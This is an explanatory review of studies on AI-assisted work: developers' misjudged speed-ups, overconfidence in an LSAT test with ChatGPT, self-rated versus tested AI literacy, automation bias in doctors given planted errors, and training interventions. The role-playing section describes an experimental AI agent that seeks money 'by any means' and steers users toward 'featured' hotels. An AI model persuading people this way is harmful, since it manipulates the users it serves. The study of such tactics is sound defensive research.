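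The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated a 20% reduction. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

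The study had so few developers that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers reported.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (r = .64 with AI and .59 without), so they were not simply bad at judging time. Becker and colleagues also calculated the slowdown from times the developers had recorded themselves. The developers went wrong in comparing how long tasks took with AI to how long they would have taken without it. Someone who knows that a task took 119 minutes, and thinks AI cut the time by 20%, must believe it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. Nobody repeats the task without AI to check, so the belief can persist over any number of tasks.

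AI knowledge didn't help people predict the result. The researchers described the study to 54 machine learning experts, who expected AI to cut the time by 38%, and to 34 economists, who expected 39%. Both groups were less accurate than the developers, though unlike the developers, they had not done the work. Developers who had used Cursor before the study were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't.

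Domain expertise may have made AI less useful. The slowdown was greater on tasks developers knew more about, and some said their experience made it hard for AI to help them. A developer who already knows which line to change gains little from an assistant that has to search more than a million lines of code to find it.

These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. Although they rejected most of the AI's suggestions, they overtrusted it by overestimating how useful it was, and measuring only overreliance would not have shown this.

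Working with AI may feel easier than it is. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose et al., 2026), 20 computer science students read short Java programs with and without a chatbot. As they read, they pressed a button each time a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated, which happened every few seconds. People respond more slowly when their minds are busier. The students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had the chatbot, but they did not rate the work as more demanding. The study was small, involved novices, and measured effort rather than time. But if developers judge an assistant partly by how hard the work felt, they may overrate it, just as people overestimate their scores on a reasoning test after using AI.

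Developers may also miss some of the problems that code assistants cause. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. A developer who finishes an hour early doesn't directly experience the extra hour a colleague spends reviewing the code. However, the data are observational and come from a vendor, and other changes in the same period may explain part of the increase.

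### When developers won't work without AI

The 2025 slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals included no effect. The estimate for the returning developers went from a slowdown to a speed-up of almost the same size, although *Vibe Coding* describes their result as essentially unchanged.

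METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but considers its new data very weak evidence of how much. The main problem is that people who expected the most from AI stayed out of the study. More developers than before refused because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put some off too.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If a developer submitted nine tasks on which AI makes no difference but left out a tenth that it shortens from 20 hours to two, the experiment would show no benefit.

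Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Even if AI now speeds developers up, that does not mean they have become better at judging how much it helps. A 20% time saving might be about right for someone using today's agents, but the 2025 group gave that estimate while AI was slowing them down. For this reason, METR still treats developers' reports of very large speed-ups as unreliable. Some developers who refuse to work without AI may be right about how much time it saves them, but their refusal prevents the comparison that could confirm it.

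## AI knowledge and overconfidence in a reasoning test

The developers in METR's study misjudged how much AI was helping them, even on code they knew well. A study led by Aalto University in Finland found a similar mistake among people who took a reasoning test with ChatGPT, who overestimated their scores. Participants who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated by more.

In Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researcher Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". If so, AI knowledge makes people worse judges of their own work instead of protecting them. The study behind the release is weak evidence for this, because it measured what people said they knew about AI.

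### Twenty questions with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Each question asked about a short argument, such as what its author implied. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) appeared beside the questions, and participants had to consult it at least once for each. They rated their confidence in every answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. The study appeared as a preprint in September 2024 and in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025.

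A second study had 452 participants, some of whom worked without AI. The researchers promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

| | Right answers (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In an earlier study, 3,543 people answered the same questions without AI and averaged 9.5. People using ChatGPT in the first study scored about 3.5 points higher and overestimated their scores by about the same amount. The paper's abstract rounds one figure down to three and the other up to four. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it.

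In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores by as much as people who used ChatGPT, so it gives no evidence that ChatGPT increased the error. The first study found a larger bias with AI, but its comparison group came from the earlier research.

People using ChatGPT may have overrated it more than they overrated themselves. After the first test, they estimated on average that it would have got 17.7 questions right on its own, about four more than it really did. (A few people seem to have given impossible answers above 20, but the groups without such answers gave similar averages.) They thought they would have got only 11.6 right without it.

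Most participants also left the reasoning to ChatGPT. About three-quarters of their prompts were copies of the questions, and 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, without critically assessing its answers. Those who worked out their own answers and used ChatGPT to check them scored no higher than the others.

Participants overestimated their totals and also had little sense of which answers were doubtful. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the second study, the figure was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without it.

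### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency for people who are worst at a task to overestimate themselves most, while the best tend to underestimate themselves. Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who described it in 1999, argued that people need much the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one. Some critics think the effect is partly a statistical artefact. For example, someone who has an unlucky day will score below their usual level and so appear to overrate themselves.

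Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to separate a general tendency to overestimate from the Dunning-Kruger effect. In simplified form:

share of questions right = Φ(*θ*)

share people think they got right = Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*)

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion, *θ* is skill, *b* is the general tendency to overestimate, and *σ* represents how poorly people sense their own skill. If *σ* is 1, only skill and bias determine the estimate. If *σ* is greater than 1, estimates bunch towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves a lot and strong ones do so less or not at all.

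Without AI, *σ* was 1.78 in the earlier research and 1.53 in the second study. With ChatGPT, it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither clearly different from 1. The table shows what the first study's model implies for two people.

| Real score | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 14 of 20 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

The Dunning-Kruger effect therefore disappeared because high scorers overestimated themselves too. Low scorers did not gain any insight into how badly they had done.

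This result is weak evidence of how AI affects people of different ability, because the scores partly measured ChatGPT's ability. Nobody in the first study scored above 16, and 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, close to ChatGPT's average. A high scorer could be a good reasoner or someone who copied ChatGPT's answers. The lowest-scoring group still overestimated their scores by more than the highest-scoring group did (4.5 points compared with 1.7), but in the model, this difference results from the general bias and the limit of 20 on both scores and estimates.

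In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) uses the study to argue against the popular claim that AI simply amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. Koch suggests that people judge their ability partly by the quality of what they produce, which AI can improve without improving their understanding. He also cites an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

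Self-rated AI literacy had almost no relationship with people's scores, so it is a poor measure of the task skill that the Dunning-Kruger effect concerns. The press release nonetheless calls the finding about AI literacy a "reversal" of that effect.

### What people said they knew about AI

Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a 31-item questionnaire in three parts: technical understanding, critical appraisal, and practical application of AI. Participants rated themselves on each item. The table gives the correlations for people using ChatGPT, with the first study's result before the second's.

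| Self-rated | Overestimation of score | Average confidence | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | .21, .20 | .13, .21 | −.06, −.04 |
| Critical appraisal | .10, .14 | .25, .14 | .06, .08 |
| Practical application | .05, .09 | .24, .22 | .06, .12 |

People who rated themselves higher on technical understanding, critical appraisal or practical application of AI were more confident in their answers. Higher self-ratings on technical understanding had a statistically significant link with overestimating how well they did in both studies. The link was significant for critical appraisal only in the second study, and for practical application in neither. None of the three self-ratings significantly predicted how well people did.

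These associations are small. A correlation of .21 explains about 4% of the variation in overestimation. In the first study, someone with average self-rated technical understanding overestimated their score by about 3.5 questions. The figure would be about 4.3 for someone one standard deviation higher and about 2.7 for someone one standard deviation lower, so most of the overestimation was unrelated to AI literacy.

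In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (r = −.21). This may be more serious than misjudging their total score, because people need to know which answers to check. The correlation in the first study was weaker (r = −.10) and not significant.

### Claiming knowledge and having it

The questionnaire may have measured general confidence, which is the simplest objection to the popular reading. Self-rated AI literacy may have had the same problem in Chen and Chiu's study of health messages. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little may overestimate their AI literacy.

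The researchers report that they did not collect the questionnaire from the people who worked without AI, so they could not test this objection. If people in that group who rated their AI knowledge highly had also overestimated their scores, ChatGPT would explain little of the overestimation. Participants also completed the questionnaire after the test, so those who thought they had done well with ChatGPT may have concluded that they understood AI.

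Technical understanding predicted overestimation better than practical application did, which general confidence does not easily explain. Technical knowledge may give people too much faith in what they produce with AI. Or the technical part may have been a better way to identify people who overclaim, because high ratings on it were more unusual. Participants rated themselves 3.8 on average on that part, compared with 5.0 on the other two.

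Self-ratings are a poor substitute for tests of AI knowledge. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that measured both and found a correlation of only .055. At that level, someone in the top half for self-rated knowledge has about a 52% chance of being in the top half on a test. The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −.05 to .16, and all three studies came from one research programme. Poor tests don't seem to explain the low correlation, since scores on one of them correlated at .58 with scores on another test of AI knowledge.

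*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly more agreement between self-rated and tested AI literacy among 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The teachers rated their own AI literacy and answered 25 multiple-choice questions, including one about which classroom task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Correlations between the parts of the self-rating and the parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. Some groups of teachers overestimated their knowledge and others underestimated it.

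However, people who rate their AI literacy highly may have some real skill and still overrate it. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people recognise AI-generated video, those who reported higher AI literacy did better at the task. They were also more overconfident, by .26 to .48 standard deviations for each standard deviation of self-rated literacy, depending on the measure. This supports the link between self-rated AI knowledge and overconfidence, but it still doesn't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence.

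### Misjudging a score and accepting a wrong answer

Overestimating one's score is different from relying too much on AI. Suppose two people copy all of ChatGPT's answers and both get 14 right. One thinks ChatGPT rarely makes mistakes and estimates a score of 18, while the other estimates 14. Both accepted the same wrong answers, but only the first is overconfident.

Fernandes and colleagues did not report how often participants accepted ChatGPT's right and wrong answers. AI literacy had near-zero correlations with scores, so people who claimed more knowledge did not appear to make more or fewer mistakes. But they might have accepted more of both right and wrong answers, with the gains and losses cancelling out. Overconfidence can also accompany underreliance, as it did among people in He and colleagues' experiment who overestimated their scores and rejected correct advice.

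But overconfidence and overreliance sometimes occur together. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer. When they had access to wrong AI advice, they answered instead of saying "I don't know", their answers were more often incorrect, and they reported higher confidence. They sought advice less and answered more accurately when the researchers rewarded accuracy, so low effort probably explains part of the problem.

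### People who know less are keener to use AI

Studies that test AI knowledge seem to show the reverse. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives whom the researchers surveyed at a large European insurance company said they would market AI products to customers who knew more about AI.

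Tully and colleagues measured AI knowledge mainly with two multiple-choice tests, one of 25 questions and one of 17. A representative sample of 1,006 Americans said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as creating a recipe or inventing a funny story. Each additional correct answer on the 25-question test was associated with a 0.10-point lower preference for AI on a seven-point scale, or about one point for ten more correct answers.

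Tully and colleagues suggest that people who don't know how AI works are keener on it because it seems magical to them. They may think a chatbot needs a sense of humour to write a joke, whereas someone who knows about pattern matching finds this less mysterious. People who scored lower on AI knowledge agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and these perceptions statistically explained part of their greater enthusiasm. They were keener on AI even though they thought it less capable and feared it more.

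Tully and colleagues' final study weakens the idea that knowing more about AI makes people generally sceptical of it. Participants considered either tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, or tasks from the same fields that did not seem to need them, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People who knew more about AI were less willing to use it for the first kind of task but more willing to use it for the second. The study did not measure how well AI would have done these tasks, so the results don't show whether the choices were good ones.

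The result is also less clear for chatbots than for other AI products. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study in which 401 people reported how often they had used five types of AI tool. For image generators, website builders and other tools that do not mainly produce text, each additional standard deviation of AI knowledge was associated with about one-third lower odds of having used a tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was not significant after adjustment for age, income and other factors (p = .387). It was significant with the controls that Tully and colleagues had used, so the link may exist, but the result depends on the analysis. In Tully and colleagues' study of 234 students, those who knew less about AI were more willing to use a chatbot for written assignments.

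These findings are compatible with the Aalto study, partly because people who score highly on a test of AI knowledge are often not those who claim to know a lot about AI. The outcomes also differ, as one is the decision whether to use AI and the other is people's judgment of how well they did with it.

Both patterns could occur in the same person. An engineer who knows how language models work may not find them magical and may prefer to write her own essay. If she uses one, she may expect it to do well and overestimate the result. In one of Tully and colleagues' studies, people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable but were less keen to use it.

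Neither set of studies shows that AI knowledge makes people more or less likely to accept wrong answers. Tully and colleagues never gave participants a wrong answer to accept or reject. People who use AI often may check its output more carefully than people who rarely use it.

### Which kind of knowledge predicts errors

Researchers would need to test people's AI knowledge, ask them to rate their own knowledge, and then give them both right and wrong AI advice to settle the question. No one seems to have published such a study, but some studies have come close.

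In a 2025 study that Verí describes, Jin and colleagues gave 83 people a test of knowledge about generative AI and a questionnaire on which they rated their own ability with ChatGPT, then had them do tasks with AI help. Test scores predicted performance better than self-ratings, which had a slightly negative but non-significant association with it. This favours tested knowledge over self-rated ability, but good performance could come from writing better prompts as well as from catching the AI's mistakes.

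In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 computing students 14 Python problems with chatbot suggestions, six of them wrong. They measured directly whether students accepted wrong suggestions or rejected right ones. Neither mistake correlated significantly with AI literacy, which the students rated themselves instead of taking a test.

Students who rated their programming knowledge higher made more correct decisions about whether to follow the chatbot (r = .37), which Pitts and colleagues interpret as protection against flawed advice. But these students mainly rejected fewer correct suggestions (r = −.44), and programming knowledge had no significant correlation with accepting wrong ones. With 50 students, a correlation weaker than about .28 would not have been significant, so the results can't rule out modest protection from AI or programming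 knowledge.

Other studies link AI knowledge to trust or reliance without showing whether people avoided errors. Verí cites a test of 800 Israeli adults in which those who knew more about how to evaluate AI's claims trusted generative AI less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people more aware of AI's limitations relied on it slightly less (β = −0.049). If the AI was usually right, trusting or relying on it less could have left either group worse off.

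The relationship between AI knowledge and overconfidence may not be linear, in which case a single correlation would be misleading. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) found that, in national security decisions, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. A later comparison, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found less automation bias at the United States Military Academy than among the general public. It attributes the difference to education and training, but military personnel differ from the public in many other ways.

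Self-reports of habits may be more useful than self-reports of knowledge. Verí describes a questionnaire by Lau and colleagues about whether people verify AI output, try to understand it and reflect on its use. People who scored higher used more ways of checking and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant.

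## What AI training did for doctors and the public

Most evidence on AI knowledge comes from comparing people who already have it with people who don't, and the two groups differ in many other ways. A few randomised trials come closer to showing what teaching people about AI does, but most of their participants were not doctors. In the main trial with doctors, everyone had taken a course on AI, and only the advice they received differed.

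### Planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran this trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

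For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor belonged to scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors who received errors also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

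These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw unaltered recommendations. If scores dropped only on the three flawed cases, doctors scored about 28 points lower on each of them. If scores also dropped only among the 70% who consulted ChatGPT, those doctors scored about 40 points lower per flawed case.

Twenty hours of training therefore did not make doctors immune to ChatGPT's errors. The training may still have helped, but the trial could not show whether it did because it included no untrained doctors, who might have lost the same 28 points on each flawed case, or more. To find out, researchers would have to assign the course at random, give both groups the same sound and flawed recommendations, and compare how far each group's scores fell with the flawed ones.

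### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken note or an outdated guideline may also reach the wrong diagnosis. If the objection is right, the results from Qazi and colleagues show that doctors use the information they receive, but don't establish automation bias.

Researchers could test for automation bias by giving doctors identical flawed recommendations and telling some that ChatGPT wrote them and others that a colleague did. If doctors have this bias, those who believe the advice came from ChatGPT should make more mistakes. Experiments with lay people have had mixed results. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study gave in to an AI adviser more often than to a human one, but the two advisers also argued differently. Gallegos and colleagues changed only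 the label on the same message and found no detectable difference.

What AI training should teach doctors depends on whether they trust advice from an AI differently from advice from a person. If the source makes no difference, they may gain less from learning how language models work than from practising how to check any second opinion.

### How much trained doctors gain from good advice

Qazi's group had already tested whether an unaltered language model helps trained doctors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, 58 of whom finished. All had received AI training, including training on language models. Half could use a language model as well as conventional resources, and the rest had only conventional resources.

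Doctors with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case. The gain was far larger than the two points in Goh and colleagues' trial, where the American doctors had not taken such a course.

Training may not explain why the doctors in Pakistan improved more than the American doctors, who scored 74% without a model and so had much less room to improve. Doctors in later American trials also improved with GPT-4 without taking a 20-hour course. The trial in Pakistan can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the model, because all 60 doctors were trained.

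The training also didn't teach doctors to make full use of the model, which scored 11.5 points higher on its own than the doctors who used it. They may have rejected some of its correct suggestions or never asked for them.

Some of the 14-point gap in the later trial may reflect help the doctors didn't receive rather than harm from the planted errors. If the whole loss fell on the flawed cases, doctors in that trial scored about 57% on them (85 minus 28), well above the 42.6% that trained doctors scored without a language model in the earlier trial. This comparison is rough because the doctors were different and the cases may have been too. But a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis could still help, for example by suggesting useful tests. The later trial needed a group without ChatGPT to distinguish harm from missing help.

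### Warning lights for trained doctors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested whether warnings help doctors who already have AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 such doctors worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

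Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. Doctors could therefore still improve after the training, but the gain doesn't necessarily mean they became better judges of AI. A red light means that other models disagree with ChatGPT, which is new information about that case. A doctor who simply followed the lights would do well as long as the lights were right, but one who learned to rely on them might check less when a light was wrongly green.

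Medical students also made mistakes with AI after a lecture on its limitations. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) asked 185 second-year students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI's influence on them higher than did students whose accuracy didn't change, and Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. But the students were rating how much the AI had influenced them, so a student it had misled may have been right to give a high rating. As in the Pakistan study, there was no comparison group without the training.

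### A short text for Estonian pupils

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned AI training and then measured how often people accepted wrong advice. They gave 19 final-year school pupils in Estonia a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. Another 17 pupils read only a general introduction to ChatGPT's strengths. The training text took, on average, a little over three minutes longer to read than the introduction.

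The pupils then saw eight mathematics puzzles, each with an answer and explanation from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. In one puzzle, a man believes his clock is five minutes fast and that the correct time is 12:00, so his clock must show 12:05. ChatGPT calculated that it showed 11:55.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who read the lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% |
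| Pupils who read the introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% |

The lesson significantly reduced pupils' acceptance of right advice (p = .025), but not of wrong advice. Calculated from these averages, d′ is about 0.37 with the lesson and 0.73 without it. So, like Person B, the pupils who had the lesson were warier in general and, if anything, worse at telling right advice from wrong.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused general distrust, since that should have reduced acceptance of wrong advice as well. But acceptance of wrong advice did fall by 7 points, and with so few pupils the margin of error was about 20 points either way. General distrust therefore remains plausible, as does a useful reduction in overreliance that the experiment was too small to detect.

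Distrust was also of limited use to pupils who couldn't solve the puzzles. Across both groups, they rejected wrong advice 69 times but then chose the right answer from four options only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In most real work, unlike in a yes-or-no task, people who reject wrong advice still have to find the right answer, which takes domain expertise.

Short texts have worked better in other studies. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite a 2023 trial by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Both studies used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

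The content of the warning may matter too. Chiang and Yin told people when to expect errors, which gives them some basis for choosing which advice to doubt, unlike a general call for suspicion. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two image-classification experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau encouraged people to distrust an AI whose advice was getting worse. The encouragement did not improve performance and tended to reduce it.

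### Consultants who learned to write prompts

Training in how to use AI may even increase overreliance. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompt writing. The overview included videos and documents on how to use the tool effectively.

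About half of the consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The other consultants developed and marketed a new shoe, a job GPT-4 did well.

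| | Chose the right brand | Time on the brand problem | Quality of shoe work (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 5.9 |

On the brand problem, trained consultants did worse than untrained ones who also had GPT-4. The 11-point difference could be due to chance (p between .08 and .10, depending on the analysis), but the trained consultants also spent significantly less time on the problem. On the shoe work, where GPT-4 was strong, the trained consultants did slightly better than the untrained group. We would expect this pattern if the training made people rely more on GPT-4, whether or not it was right.

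These consultants were professionals doing tasks much like their usual work, with bonuses partly at stake, and they could have solved the brand problem without GPT-4. Graders who did not know the right answer found the recommendations of consultants with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations named the wrong brand. A manager would therefore have had less reason to question them.

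The overview taught people to get more out of AI, whereas the Estonian text also described AI's failures, so the two trials tested different kinds of training. GPT-4 is old, and a current model might solve the brand problem easily, but the same thing could still happen with problems it gets wrong.

### Practice in a French school

Two hours of practice seems to have helped schoolchildren more selectively. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French school. The pupils learned how language models work and fail. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt if necessary.

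Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the others used 66.7%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the complete prompts they used (74.4% and 79.2%). After using an incomplete prompt, the workshop pupils asked a follow-up question about twice as often as the others (59.2% compared with 27.9%). They were also more accurate in judging the chatbot's answers.

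The workshop group's better habits led to only slightly higher scores on the problems, an average of 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3 for the others. The group was not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (d′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28), so the workshop may mainly have encouraged pupils to act on doubts they already had. Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes about AI predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores.

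Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups by timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, so one group may have been better at science to begin with. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were less diligent, leaving them out would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

### Playing the part of a language model

Resisting persuasion is a different skill from catching an error in a maths puzzle or a diagnosis. *Train Yourself as an LLM* tested this skill in 274 American adults, 141 of whom took a role-playing lesson. For about 15 minutes, they went through the three main stages of a language model's training: predicting the next word in a text, imitating example answers to questions, and choosing between two acceptable answers according to which would earn the higher reward. A score rose or fell with each choice.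 The other 133 watched a video about the history of AI.

Everyone then met an AI agent in one of three situations, chosen at random:

- The agent asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children.
- The agent tried to get money by any means, without a specific cause.
- The agent helped to book a hotel in New York for under $200 a night, and gave certain hotels priority by marking them as "featured".

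People who had taken the lesson gave in less often in all three situations. Their odds of giving in were 42% lower overall, but the confidence interval ran from 1% to 66%, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing. The level of AI expertise people reported before the experiment did not significantly predict whether they gave in.

The lesson raised self-reported AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70, but the increase did not explain the reduction in persuasion. People who rated their literacy higher after the lesson or the video were no less likely to give in (β = −.04, p = .72). Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so this doesn't explain the difference between them either. Since self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know about AI, the lesson may have taught them something useful that the questionnaire did not measure.

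The role-playing may also have worked by teaching people about persuasion, as the three-minute lesson on fraud tactics did. Participants saw manipulative messages, wrote weight-loss advice that appealed to credibility and logic, and learned how models use emotion and personal details. The history video covered none of this. To find out which part of the role-playing helped, researchers would have to compare it with a version that explained how models work but left out the persuasion tactics.

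People who had taken the lesson were also less likely to agree to the charity appeal, so it seems to have made them resist good requests as well as bad ones. The researchers acknowledge this possible drawback but see signs of discernment in the amounts people offered. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the lesson offered the charity more than the others ($72 compared with $63) and offered the agent with no cause less ($43 compared with $61).

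This is weak evidence of discernment. Participants knew they weren't giving real money, and the comparison leaves out everyone who refused. If the lesson mainly discouraged half-hearted donors, the average donation would rise without anyone becoming more generous. Refusing to donate also isn't a mistake the way rejecting a correct diagnosis is, so the experiment can't show whether people became better at telling good advice from bad.

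Participants met the agent in the same session as the lesson, and nobody tested them later, so the effect may have faded, as the fraud lesson's did.

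## Incidents in which AI specialists were misled

The doctors, pupils and consultants who took AI training had at most about twenty hours of it. Three incidents show that people who have studied AI or its effects for years can be misled too. In two of them, work under specialists' names contained references that an AI model had invented. In the third, an engineer believed a chatbot's claims about itself. The evidence that these people know about AI comes from their jobs and publications, not from self-ratings.

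### An expert witness on deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, usually made with AI. Minnesota bans spreading them in some circumstances to hurt a candidate or influence an election, and two plaintiffs challenged this law in 2024 in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with a declaration that Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, signed under penalty of perjury. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion*.

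Hancock explained the error in a second declaration. He had written bullet points and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn them into paragraphs. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), he had typed "[cite]" wherever he still needed a reference, and GPT-4o replaced these reminders with invented references. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes Hancock as saying that he pasted the text into his document and edited it extensively, but overlooked the false references because the reminders were gone.

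He knew that chatbots invent things. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024) quotes a February 2023 interview in which he warned that they could "make stuff up". He had planned to find the references himself, but GPT-4o removed the cue to do so and left text that looked finished. His mistake therefore resembles the omission errors that people make when a machine fails to flag something.

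The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that because Hancock claimed to know the field, a careful review would have turned up articles he had never heard of. This is a fair point, since domain expertise should help someone notice an unfamiliar title, but only if they read the reference list.

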